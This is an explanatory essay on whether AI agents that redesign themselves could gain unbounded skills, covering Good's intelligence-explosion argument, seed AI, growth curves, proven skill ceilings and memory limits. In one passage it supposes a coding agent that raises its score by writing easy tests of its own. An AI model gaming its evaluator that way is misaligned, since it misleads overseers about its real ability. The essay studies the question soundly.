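# Could self-redesigning artificial agents acquire unbounded skills through recursive self-improvement?

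## Self-redesign and recursive self-improvement: the terms and their origin

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves its own design and the improved version then carries out the next round of improvement. The idea is nearly as old as research on artificial intelligence (AI). It began as an argument that machines able to design machines would far surpass human ability, and until recently nobody had a working system to try it on. ICLR (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, devoted a workshop to the subject, and the organisers pointed to agents that already rewrite their own prompts and code.

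Such a process would not necessarily raise an agent's skills without limit. A system might redesign itself once and be unable to do it again, or it might continue forever but gain less each time. The common terms don't distinguish between these cases.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Spelled out, the reasoning from there goes as follows:

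1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer of machines than any person.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
5. The better machine is a better designer in turn, and can design one better again, and so on.

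Good states the first three steps and then the conclusion, an "intelligence explosion" after which people need to invent nothing further. Steps 4 and 5 are a reconstruction of what must come in between, and they are where the argument can fail. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reprints Good's passage beside similar ones by Marvin Minsky and John von Neumann from the same period.

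Step 4 picks the wrong opponent. Good's definition sets the machine above any one person, but no one person builds such a machine. Thousands do, over decades, on top of each other's work, and a machine could beat each of them singly without beating what they made together. (Running many copies of the machine might close the gap, but that is an extra assumption.)

Step 5 works only if "better" means better at design in particular, and by enough to matter. The philosopher David Chalmers made this an explicit premise, the proportionality thesis. As Yampolskiy reports it, the thesis holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. With this premise, Chalmers can argue by mathematical induction from a first AI to a superintelligent one some number of generations later. Without it, each machine might improve on its parent by only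 half as much as the parent improved on the grandparent, and intelligence would level off at a fixed limit.

Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. But he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The leading AI systems of 2026 run on artificial neural networks, though in software on ordinary digital chips.

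### Seed AI and Life 3.0

Good's argument starts from a machine that is already more intelligent than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of AI, asked how a less intelligent system might reach that level. His answer was "seed AI", which the Foresight Institute's early notice of the work, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, describes as an AI that can "understand and rewrite its own source code".

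Most of the difficulty is in getting the AI to understand itself. According to Yudkowsky, a young seed AI understands only small parts of itself. Its programmers have to tell it what counts as better for each part, and they do nearly all of the important work. The AI's own contributions matter only once it is already fairly intelligent, so recursive self-improvement is not an easy way to create intelligence in the first place.

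Yudkowsky also divided any improving process into an improver and the content it works on. Human culture accumulated at an accelerating rate while the improver, the human brain, stayed roughly the same. LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, has a wiki entry on the subject that classifies human progress as self-improvement but not as recursive, because people still think with the brains they had fifty thousand years ago.

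The physicist Max Tegmark drew a similar line starting from biology. In an extract from his book *Life 3.0*, which appeared as Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, Tegmark defines life very broadly, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate, and sorts it by what it can design:

- **Life 1.0** designs neither its hardware nor its software. A bacterium that swims towards sugar never learned to do so; evolution wrote the rule into its DNA.
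- **Life 2.0** designs much of its software and makes do with the hardware evolution gave it. Humans are the main example.
- **Life 3.0** designs both.

Software here means all the algorithms and knowledge an organism uses to decide what to do, so a person who learns French adds to their software. Tegmark estimates that human synapses can store roughly 100 terabytes and human DNA about a gigabyte, so adults cannot have inherited most of what they know. The categories are not sharply divided. Mice, which learn a good deal but cannot pass it on through language, might be Life 1.1, and people with pacemakers and artificial knees might be Life 2.1.

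An agent's place in Tegmark's scheme doesn't depend on how well its redesign goes. An agent with full control over its code and its chips would be Life 3.0 even if it made itself less intelligent. Tegmark also presents the three kinds of life as historical stages, which is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

### A coding agent that edits itself

An *agent* observes its situation, chooses actions towards a goal, and repeats. For example, a language model acts as an agent when it fixes bugs in a large program by reading a bug report, opening files, writing a change, running the tests, looking at the result and trying again. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that a model that answers one question and stops is not an agent, though the same model inside a loop with tools and memory is.

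The agent's *software* consists of its code, its stored knowledge and its weights, which are the numbers in the model that training adjusts. Its *hardware* is the chips, memory and energy supply it runs on, plus the sensors and moving parts if it is a robot. The *scaffold*, which many papers call the harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. An *evaluator* is whatever determines whether a change counts as an improvement. It can be a proof, a test, another model or a person. The coding agent's evaluator is a suite of tests.

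*Self-redesign* means that the agent changes its own design or designs a *successor*, a new version or a new system that replaces it. The coding agent could do this at several depths.

A coding agent might notice that it often forgets to run the tests, and add a reminder to its standing prompt. It might rewrite its scaffold so that it drafts five fixes and keeps the one that passes the most tests. At a deeper level, it could collect its own successful fixes, write a training script and produce a model with new weights. It could also design a chip that runs the model faster, although somebody would still have to make the chip.

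*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts existing systems by much the same layers but leaves out the chip. Yampolskiy counts a memory upgrade as recursive self-improvement only if the system engineers a faster kind of memory, not if it acquires more of the kind it has. The distinction is needed because almost any program gets better when its owner buys it more memory.

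### Learning, self-modification, self-improvement, recursion

How deep an edit goes is one thing. What sort of process it belongs to is another, and four sorts regularly share a name.

*Learning* changes what an agent knows or how it acts, through a procedure that stays fixed. When the company's engineers retrain the coding agent every month with the same recipe, the agent learns but doesn't redesign itself. *Self-modification* means that the agent changes its own design, whether or not the change is an improvement. Yampolskiy's example is a computer virus that rewrites its code to escape detection without becoming more capable. Self-modification counts as *self-improvement* if the evaluator scores the new version higher. Self-improvement is *recursive* when the improved version carries out the next round.

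Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, put the difference into two equations. Write $x_t$ for the learner at round $t$ (what the agent can do), $\varphi_t$ for the improver (how it gets better at doing it), and $D_t$ for the experience available:

$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

In the left-hand equation, the current improver $\varphi$ uses experience to update the learner $x$. In the right-hand equation, a revision procedure $R$ updates the improver. Ordinary learning keeps $\varphi_{t+1} = \varphi_t$ at every step. Recursion starts when a revised $\varphi$ is used in the left-hand equation for later updates. Their example is a robot learning to grasp. If failed grasps adjust its grasping policy, only $x$ changes. If the robot works out that its data contain too few cases of objects slipping, changes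 how it collects data, and keeps that change, then $\varphi$ changes too.

Whether a change to a part is recursive depends on what the agent uses the part for. Adding one sentence to the coding agent's prompt can be a recursive change if the sentence is about how to revise prompts. A new chip used only to serve customers is not a recursive change, however much engineering it took.

None of this guarantees that the new improver is any good. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. A recursive process can also stop yielding gains. In Yampolskiy's illustration, a program that optimises other programs is run on its own source code. The first pass yields a gain of perhaps 20%, the second 3%, and a few passes later nothing. To establish that an improver has improved,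 Han and colleagues call for a controlled comparison that gives the old and new improvers identical learners and equal resources, then tests which one produces the better learner.

Some definitions of recursive self-improvement assume that it succeeds, which is the point most in dispute. Yampolskiy counts a system as recursively self-improving only if it "gets better at getting better", and in theory such a system escapes diminishing returns. The weaker definition requires only that the improved version carry out the next round of improvement, and leaves open how large the gains will be.

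### What "self" refers to

Suppose the coding agent trains a new model, writes a new scaffold for it, and the company deletes the old version. It is unclear what has improved *itself*. Yampolskiy notes that if most of the code changes from one generation to the next, the code cannot be what makes the generations one self. He suggests describing the system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a "purely structural way", to mean that the process feeds back into itself. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and adds that "we are not there yet".

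Describing self-redesign as the creation of successors loses very little when the question is about skills. Each generation has to pass on the ability to carry out the next round of improvement. Yampolskiy's condition about goals matters a great deal to anyone who has to live with the result, but successors whose goals drift could still gain skills.

The harder case is improvement by a group of people and AI systems rather than by a single agent. At an AI laboratory, people choose the experiments, AI systems write much of the code, and together they produce the next model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this combined process and allows the system to include human researchers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise reads Good as describing feedback in technological development, which need not involve a program that rewrites its own code. Yampolskiy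 calls improvement by a team of people and machines "indirect" recursive improvement, but he doubts that the present version counts as self-improvement when the scientists themselves stay the same.

The human brain has not improved itself in fifty thousand years, but a whole industrial economy, which uses its tools to make better tools, has been recursively improving itself for centuries. Both descriptions fit the same events but draw the boundary of the system in different places, so a claim that something improves itself means little unless it specifies that boundary.

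The boundary also determines what counts as outside help. A *closed loop* is an improvement process that receives no new data, judgments or resources from outside. Chen and colleagues use the phrase for any loop without human review, which is a much weaker condition. A coding agent that tests its changes on live servers without human review is closed in their sense but not in the stricter one, because each test gives it new data from the servers.

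### Fixed and changing evaluators

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers, most of them from 2026, and sorted them by what improves and by who checks the changes. The improvement can be in the system's behaviour in use, the weights it gets from training, its evaluator, or the research process that produces such systems. Either a person reviews each change, people audit an automatic signal, or no person is involved.

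They mainly distinguish *bounded self-refinement*, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from *open-ended* recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria for improvement or the mechanism that produces it. Nearly all the papers fall on the bounded side. This is good evidence of what researchers publish but weaker evidence of what exists, because companies keep some of their most advanced work private.

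If the coding agent's evaluator is a fixed suite of 500 tests, an agent that passes all 500 can't raise its score any further. If the agent can write new tests, it can keep raising its score, but it could do so indefinitely by writing easy ones, without getting any better at fixing bugs.

So skill may not grow even if the evaluator changes, and a fixed evaluator does not always limit it, despite the word "bounded". A program that checks mathematical proofs always applies the same rules, but there is no top score because there is always a harder theorem to prove, whereas the coding agent stops improving when its tests run out.

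### The claims inside the question

To hold that an agent could gain unbounded skills by redesigning itself, where *unbounded* means eventually exceeding any level one names, is to hold all of the following:

1. The agent can change its own software and hardware, or design a successor that replaces it.
2. Some of the changes within its reach are improvements, and its evaluator can tell which.
3. The improved version can do the same again, even if it is more complex than its predecessor and harder to understand.
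4. Every round gets the knowledge, computing power, energy and materials it needs, from inside the boundary or from outside.
5. The gains do not shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total.
6. Neither logic nor physics sets a top level for the skills in question. A top level would force the gains to dwindle, but they can also dwindle with no top level anywhere in sight.

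## What it would mean for skills to be unbounded

A *skill* is reliable performance on a class of tasks under stated resources. One skill of the coding agent is fixing nine out of ten reported bugs in Python programs within an hour on one server. "Good at programming" is too vague to describe a skill in this sense, because it leaves out how often the agent succeeds, on which programs and with how much computing power. The definition includes resources because, with unlimited time, even a program that tried every possible edit would eventually pass the tests.

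Whether a skill is unbounded also depends on how it is measured. Suppose the agent fixes 90% of bugs, then 99%, then 99.9%. Its success rate can never exceed 100%, but the number of bugs it fixes for each one it fails to fix rises from 9 to 99 to 999 and has no upper limit. Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone who calls a skill unbounded has to say which measure they are using.

An agent's skills could be unbounded in *depth* (it gets better without limit at one task), in *breadth* (it can do ever more tasks) or in *scale* (it does the same tasks ever faster, or ever more of them at once). It can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. For example, a thousand copies of a coding agent fix a thousand times as many bugs, but none of them can fix a bug that the original always fails to fix.

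Greater speed or size does sometimes produce new abilities. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) describe in *Checkers Is Solved* how they spent 1989 to 1996 working out the result of every checkers position with eight or fewer pieces, then stopped because the rest of the game was still too hard. In 2001 newer computers repeated those seven years of work in a month. The team started again and solved the game six years later. How far an agent could increase its speed and size ultimately depends on energy and matter.

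### Three shapes of growth

Write $s_n$ for an agent's skill after $n$ rounds of redesign. "It can always improve" means that $s_{n+1} > s_n$ for every $n$. "It can exceed any level" means that for every level $L$, however high, there is some round $n$ with $s_n > L$. The second statement doesn't follow from the first, as a few numbers show:

| Skill | Some values | Reaches 10 | Reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
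| $1 - 1/2^n$ after $n$ rounds | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 | never | never |
| $\log_2 n$ after $n$ rounds | 0, 1, 1.58, 2 | round 1,024 | about round 1,000,000 |
| $1/(T-t)$ at year $t$, with $T = 10$ | 0.1 at the start, 0.2 at year 5, 1 at year 9 | year 9.9 | year 9.95 |

An agent on the top row improves in every round forever, but its skill never reaches 1. On the logarithmic row, the agent eventually passes every level, so its skill is strictly unbounded, but getting from 20 to 30 takes about a billion more rounds. In practice, its owners would say it had stopped improving. The bottom row shows explosive growth. The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

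An agent that improves every round will eventually exceed any skill level if each gain is at least some fixed amount $d$, since it passes level $L$ after at most about $L/d$ rounds. Without such a minimum, whether its skill is bounded depends on how fast the gains shrink. Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never total more than 1. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually exceed any bound, though their total grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The gains shrink in both cases, so someone watching only the first dozen rounds could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

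The philosopher David Thorstad says in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that most models of an intelligence explosion have the shape of the bottom row. He cites one by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. As a warning, he points to a well-known 1960 model of world population, in which the number of people reached infinity by 2026. Population had been growing in roughly that way, but growth then slowed, and the United Nations has since projected that population will level off at around 11 billion. When a formula reaches infinity on a definite date, it is sensible to assume that it stops being true some time before. So growth can be explosive for decades and still be bounded, and unbounded growth can be very slow.

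### Skills with a ceiling

Some skills have a top level, and in a few cases people have proved where it is.

Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions. Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game through all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the opening until they reached positions they had already solved. They showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their program has a strategy that never loses, so no redesign of software or hardware will produce a player that can beat it. The best human was already close to this limit. Marion Tinsley, the greatest player in the game's history, lost three games between 1950 and 1991.

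The program could still be faster, because it stores only the top of its proof and recomputes the rest as needed, at about two minutes a search. It could also win more often. The proof shows how to avoid losing but not always how to punish an opponent's mistake, so a player with a talent for setting traps might score better against people. But that skill is bounded too, since no player can do better than winning every game.

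*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that Othello, too, is a draw with perfect play. Perfect play also exists in chess and Go, but Takizawa points out that the superhuman programs for those games don't achieve it. Those programs play far better than any human, but we can infer little from that about how much better a perfect player would be.

Predictive accuracy has a limit whenever the outcome is partly random. Nobody can call a fair coin toss in advance correctly more than half the time in the long run. In less simple cases, the limit is hard to find. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, split a forecaster's error into parts that better data or a better model could remove and a remainder that nothing could. They argue that nobody can tell how large the remainder is, because an outcome that looks random on today's data may be predictable from data nobody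 has collected. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) explains that children with identical records turn out differently because things happen to them after data collection ends, and because researchers leave out facts they could have recorded or record them too coarsely. An agent able to redesign its own sensors could record more facts in finer detail, but it would still have to wait for the later events.

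Weather forecasting illustrates two of the growth shapes. Small errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless. A 1966 study of an early computer model found that they doubled every five days. If that held for errors of every size, each halving of the measurement error would add five days to the forecast range, which would grow without bound, like a logarithm. But if smaller errors double faster, each halving adds less than the one before, and the gains can add up to a finite limit. Meteorologists have long held that small-scale errors grow fast enough to impose a limit of about two weeks.

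Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that figure. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, by working back from the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86%. In a smaller set of runs with higher numerical precision, some skill lasted to 33 days. Forecasters can't use this method because it requires knowing the later weather, and nobody has shown how to find such good starting conditions in time. When the same adjusted conditions went into a different model, the error fell by at most 21%, which suggests that part of the adjustment was making up for GraphCast's own faults. Even with these limitations, the results make the two-week figure look more like an estimate than a fixed limit.

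Matrix multiplication is the example closest to AI, since neural networks spend much of their computing time on it. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with $n$ rows takes $n^3$ multiplications by the school method. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had reached about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. On 24 November it released a second proof, showing that no lower exponent is achievable, and formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the November paper also gives a bound for each size: for any $n$ of at least 2, an exact arithmetic method needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The Lean version covers the exponent but not this exact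 constant. For tables with 10,000 rows the bound is 500 million, compared with a trillion by the school method. If the constant is right, no agent, however intelligent, can reduce that count by more than a factor of 2,000.

Most of that factor is still out of practical reach. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, built an explicit algorithm whose exponent comes as close to 9/4 as one likes, but called it "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. That leaves plenty of work to do on constants. The theorem also bounds the number of operations, not the running time, so faster chips still help. It doesn't cover the easier case of a table known to be mostly zeros.

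A long plateau is weak evidence of a limit, and so is a widely expected round number. Before the November proof, the best known exponent had stayed near 2.37 for decades, and an observer might have taken that for the limit. Many specialists expected the true value to be 2, which the proof rules out.

### Ever more tasks

An agent that can no longer improve at one skill can turn to another. But to call its range of skills unbounded, we need a rule that stops trivial variations from counting as new skills. For example, a program that adds two-digit numbers can also add three-digit numbers, four-digit numbers and so on, but these infinitely many tasks all use the same skill.

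Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that helps with this. They take a system that produces a sequence of artifacts (aircraft designs, say, or game strategies) and an observer who tries to predict them. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts. Then the two conditions are:

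- **Novel:** for every $t$ and every $T > t$ there is a later $T'$ with $\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$. Something less predictable is always on its way.
- **Learnable:** $\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)$ whenever $t < t' < T$. Seeing more of the past always makes the future easier to predict.

(This is not the sense in which Chen and colleagues use "open-ended", which is for systems that change their own criteria of improvement.)

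The conditions exclude random noise. A viewer of television static soon learns that it is uniform noise, and after that it is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, each switch is a surprise, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the output isn't learnable. The endless additions also fail the conditions, at least for an observer who knows how to add.

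The definition also admits other trivial novelty, because the observer decides what counts as an error. Hughes and colleagues intend this, since their definition has no separate test of whether an artifact is interesting. An observer who cared only about typefaces could judge a laboratory open-ended because of the fonts in its papers. The novelty condition is also weaker than it looks. It requires only that a less predictable artifact always comes later, which is another version of "it can always improve". If the error is $1 - 1/2^{T-t}$, both conditions hold forever, but the error never reaches 1.

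Open-endedness also doesn't measure breadth. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plays only one game, yet it counts as open-ended for human experts because they can learn from its strategies and still lose to its next ones. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing novel in it. Researchers have also found strategies easy enough for amateurs to learn that defeat re-implementations of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, so a long run of discoveries still left gaps in how well these programs played Go.

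Broader systems have also stopped producing novelty. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, levelled off after about a month. A larger network or more tasks extended the range of what it could do. Hughes and colleagues expect POET, which evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that cross them, to stop producing novelty once its agents can solve every course that its settings can describe. Both systems had a finite set of possible tasks from the start.

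A system can also stop being open-ended because the observer can no longer learn from it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone who reads Wikipedia in order of difficulty and eventually forgets the early articles, so can no longer learn from the later ones. An agent might keep acquiring skills long after every human observer had lost track, and it would then no longer be open-ended for those observers. The definition is therefore a poor test of how far a system's own skills extend, though it is a good test of whether people can learn from the system.

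### Whether general ability has a single scale

The question would be simpler if every agent had a level of general intelligence, because we could then ask whether that level has a limit. Thorstad reads Good's argument as assuming that agents have such a level. He grants the assumption for the sake of argument, but asks what "intelligence" means in a claim that it has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years.

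The case for a single scale comes from a method psychologists use on people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a common factor, *g*, lies behind all of them. Statistical analysis can find the single dimension that accounts for the most variation in scores on a set of tests. In humans, this dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The share is higher for language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports 79.4% for a snapshot of frontier models.

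The findings are mixed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis of 29 models that found distinct factors, including one for reasoning. Krakauer found that the common factor's share peaked at 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% once models trained for long reasoning arrived. But the 64% figure rests on four models, too few to establish a trend.

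A high share can also arise because later models are better at nearly everything, since their developers had more computing power and data and tried to improve all the scores at once. Similarly, children with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older. Krakauer points out that a statistical factor can summarise a set of scores without being an ability that causes them.

Even if the factor is real, we can't infer from it that skills are unbounded. Krakauer's version runs from 0 for the weakest model in the sample to 100 for the strongest, so a better model would become the new 100. The underlying benchmarks stop at 100% correct. Once the best models all score above 90%, a test hardly separates them, and researchers replace it with a harder one, which changes the scale.

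Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a theoretical definition of intelligence in 2007 that doesn't depend on which models are in the sample. They defined it as the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they meant all environments that a computer could simulate. Their measure adds up an agent's results across these environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Because the weights sum to at most one and each result is at most one, the total can't exceed one. In a toy version where the *n*th task has weight 1/2<sup>n</sup>, an agent that masters one more task in every round scores 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, never reaching 1 even though the number of tasks it masters grows without limit.

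Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the idea of general intelligence is a mistake. They say humans seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are bad at. Even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem, and add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each.

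Both arguments are weaker than they sound. The theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, whereas real tasks share a lot of structure. The energy argument assumes that nothing learned on one task helps with the next, but learning to read once helps a person get better at law, cookery and chemistry.

In reply to the same line of argument, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have said that the human brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain ever has enough, and that within its real limits it can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Much of the disagreement is over whether to let time and memory grow as the task requires, as Hassabis and Musk do, or to hold them fixed, as Goldfeder and colleagues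 do. An agent that redesigns its own hardware falls between these cases, because it can keep adding memory but always has a finite amount.

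## What a universal computer can and cannot gain by redesigning itself

An ordinary laptop is a *universal computer*, which means that with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can run. The comparison of the brain to a computer relies on this property. It is not obvious what an agent would gain by redesigning itself, because its present machine could also run whatever program a better agent would run.

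Alan Turing worked out the idea of a universal computer in 1936. He imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, following a fixed table of rules, and he showed that one such machine can do the work of all the others. Its operator writes another machine's rules on the tape, and the universal machine carries them out, so it can take on a new task without being rebuilt.

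*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) sets out two claims that extend the limits of Turing machines to other systems. The *Church-Turing thesis* holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a clerk could work out by rote with pen and paper. The *physical Church-Turing thesis* holds that it can compute anything that any physical system can. The argument for the physical version is that quantum mechanics seems to govern everything, a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Neither thesis is a theorem, and new physics could overturn the second. But if it holds, no chip an agent designs will compute a function that a Turing machine can't. New hardware can only reduce the time or other resources that a computation takes, as quantum computers do for factoring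 large numbers.

### Programs, memory, speed and sensors

A computer can run many programs that nobody has written yet. A laptop made in 2010 plays much better chess with a program written in 2026 than with any program available in 2010, even though its hardware is the same. When an agent redesigns its software, it is searching for better programs among the ones its machine could already run.

Memory is a harder limit. Turing's tape is endless, but a real machine stores a finite number of bits, $n$ in total, including its code, weights, notes and the contents of its processor. It therefore has at most $2^n$ states. What it does next depends only on its state and its input, so it has the same skills whenever it is in the same state. An agent that gains a skill in every round and never loses one can therefore never return to an earlier state, which limits it to at most $2^n - 1$ such rounds,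 however good its software is.

That number is usually too large to be a practical limit. A machine with 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. The limit is much tighter when the skills have nothing in common. If an agent might need any combination of $k$ unrelated skills, its memory must distinguish $2^k$ combinations, which takes at least $k$ bits. Real skills take far more than one bit each. If each skill takes a megabyte, a terabyte drive can hold only a million of them.

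The same counting rules out some very simple tasks. A machine with $n$ bits cannot receive an arbitrary list of $n+1$ zeros and ones and then repeat it from memory. There are twice as many lists as states, so at least two lists leave the machine in the same state, and it then gives the same answer for both.

An agent can save memory by replacing a list with a rule. A few lines of code for addition can replace an endless table of sums, though the agent still needs more working memory for longer numbers. Yampolskiy observes that any external memory a system can write to becomes part of the system, so storing data elsewhere doesn't avoid the memory limit.

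So an agent whose skills grow without bound needs memory that grows without bound, and rewriting software on fixed hardware can't be enough. The agent needs more hardware, but it doesn't have to be better hardware. An unlimited number of identical memory chips would meet this need, as long as something could read them.

Speed matters because many tasks have a time limit. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives the example of Intel's 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it were made fast enough. How much a faster chip helps depends on the task. If a problem takes twice as long for each item added to it, a chip a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) points out that even exponential growth in computing power is too slow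 for problems whose computing requirements grow faster than exponentially. Walsh also concedes that such results mostly concern the worst cases, and that much of AI consists of shortcuts that work well in practice.

Sensors add something that no amount of computing can replace. Lu (2026), in *The Computational Boundary of Inference*, gives a short proof. If two situations produce exactly the same observation but call for different answers, no rule based on that observation can be right in both. Suppose a robot with a black-and-white camera has to sort red apples from green ones that come out the same shade of grey. It can think for a century, or generate a million training examples from its own pictures, and it will still have no way to tell them apart. A colour camera solves the problem at once. (The proof is about guaranteed answers. A robot that knows most of the apples are red can still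 do better than chance.)

Moving parts can help in the same way, because an arm can hold an apple up to better light. They also add skills directly. A program might plan every step of a kidney operation perfectly, but it can't perform it without something to hold the scalpel.

### A threshold for unlimited improvement

An agent could have growing memory, fast chips and excellent sensors and still be very bad at finding better programs. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asks whether there is a level of ability from which a learning system can improve itself without limit. Hall calls this level "universality", by analogy with the universal computer, but the two kinds of universality are very different. Every laptop is universal in Turing's sense, apart from its finite memory, but that doesn't make it improve itself.

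Reaching human level would not prove that a system had crossed the threshold. Suppose people eventually build an AI as intelligent as themselves. That AI can then build another at the same level, which can build another, and so on forever without any of them being better than the first. Good's argument works only if each machine can build a better one, and being able to build an equal doesn't imply that.

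Hall also separates the threshold from speed. Hall estimates that ten years of progress in chips would make a human-level AI a thousand times as fast as a person. It could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. (Hall also says it could read a book in one second, which is optimistic, since a book that takes a person six hours would take it about 20 seconds.) But running faster would not enable a system to form a concept that it could never form at a slower speed.

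Hall collects three arguments that no such threshold exists. First, every animal learns, but only up to a point, and chimpanzees will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI. Second, for fifty years, programs meant to improve themselves had eventually stopped improving. Third, any learner needs a bias, an inclination towards some patterns over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it too slow to be useful.

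On the other side, Hall cites Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones. Given enough data, this method finds any regularity that a program could produce. No computer can carry it out exactly, but computers can approximate it more and more closely without having to stop at any fixed level. So ever better learners exist in theory, but the theory doesn't establish whether any of them could find its own successor, or what resources the search would take.

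Hall's other main argument compares humans with their evolutionary relatives. Chimpanzees have almost the same genes as people, and Neanderthals had larger brains, yet Neanderthal technology stayed essentially constant for 100,000 years. Hall thinks only a difference in kind can explain so large a difference in results, and proposes that humans have a general, unlimited learning ability. But a different kind of learning ability could still have limits. People might have crossed a threshold that lets them build on each other's inventions, yet still be unable to learn some things.

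Hall is most persuaded by an argument about the scientific community. Individuals forget, age, die and get stuck in their ways, but science as a whole replaces its members and even its basic assumptions, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. Anyone who can build one human-level machine can build a community of them, so machines can cross the threshold too.

This is a good argument that a group can get past limits that stop each of its members, but weaker evidence that the group has no limit of its own. A few centuries of growth fit a bounded curve as well as an unbounded one. Science was also adding people, libraries and instruments throughout that time, so it was never a fixed system redesigning itself.

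Hall suspects that the average person falls just below the threshold and that research scientists, with an IQ of about 140, are above it, while admitting that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. Hall therefore expects a self-improving AI to need a whole community of scientist-level machines, which would slow any takeoff. Software is easy to copy, so supplying enough machines is easy, but supplying variety is harder. In Hall's account, a community succeeds because its members have different biases and some turn out to be right, but copies of one program all start with the same bias.

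Hall expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of the field. That forecast has failed badly, since AI systems now write much of the code at the laboratories that build them.

### Universal explainers

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch puts every person above the threshold. He describes people as universal explainers, meaning that a person can in principle understand anything that can be explained. Some people think faster or remember more than others, but computers can supply speed and memory. On this view, there is no higher kind of mind for an AI to become. Hall reaches nearly the same conclusion, but conditionally. He writes that if human intelligence is universal, machines will differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

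Deutsch's conclusion doesn't follow from Turing's result alone. It also requires understanding to be universal, so that a mind able to explain some things can explain anything, which may be true but isn't something Turing proved. A person with pen and paper can follow the steps of any program, including that of a superintelligent AI, without understanding what the program does. For example, a clerk who knew no Chinese could work through a translation program by hand and produce perfect Chinese without learning anything from it.

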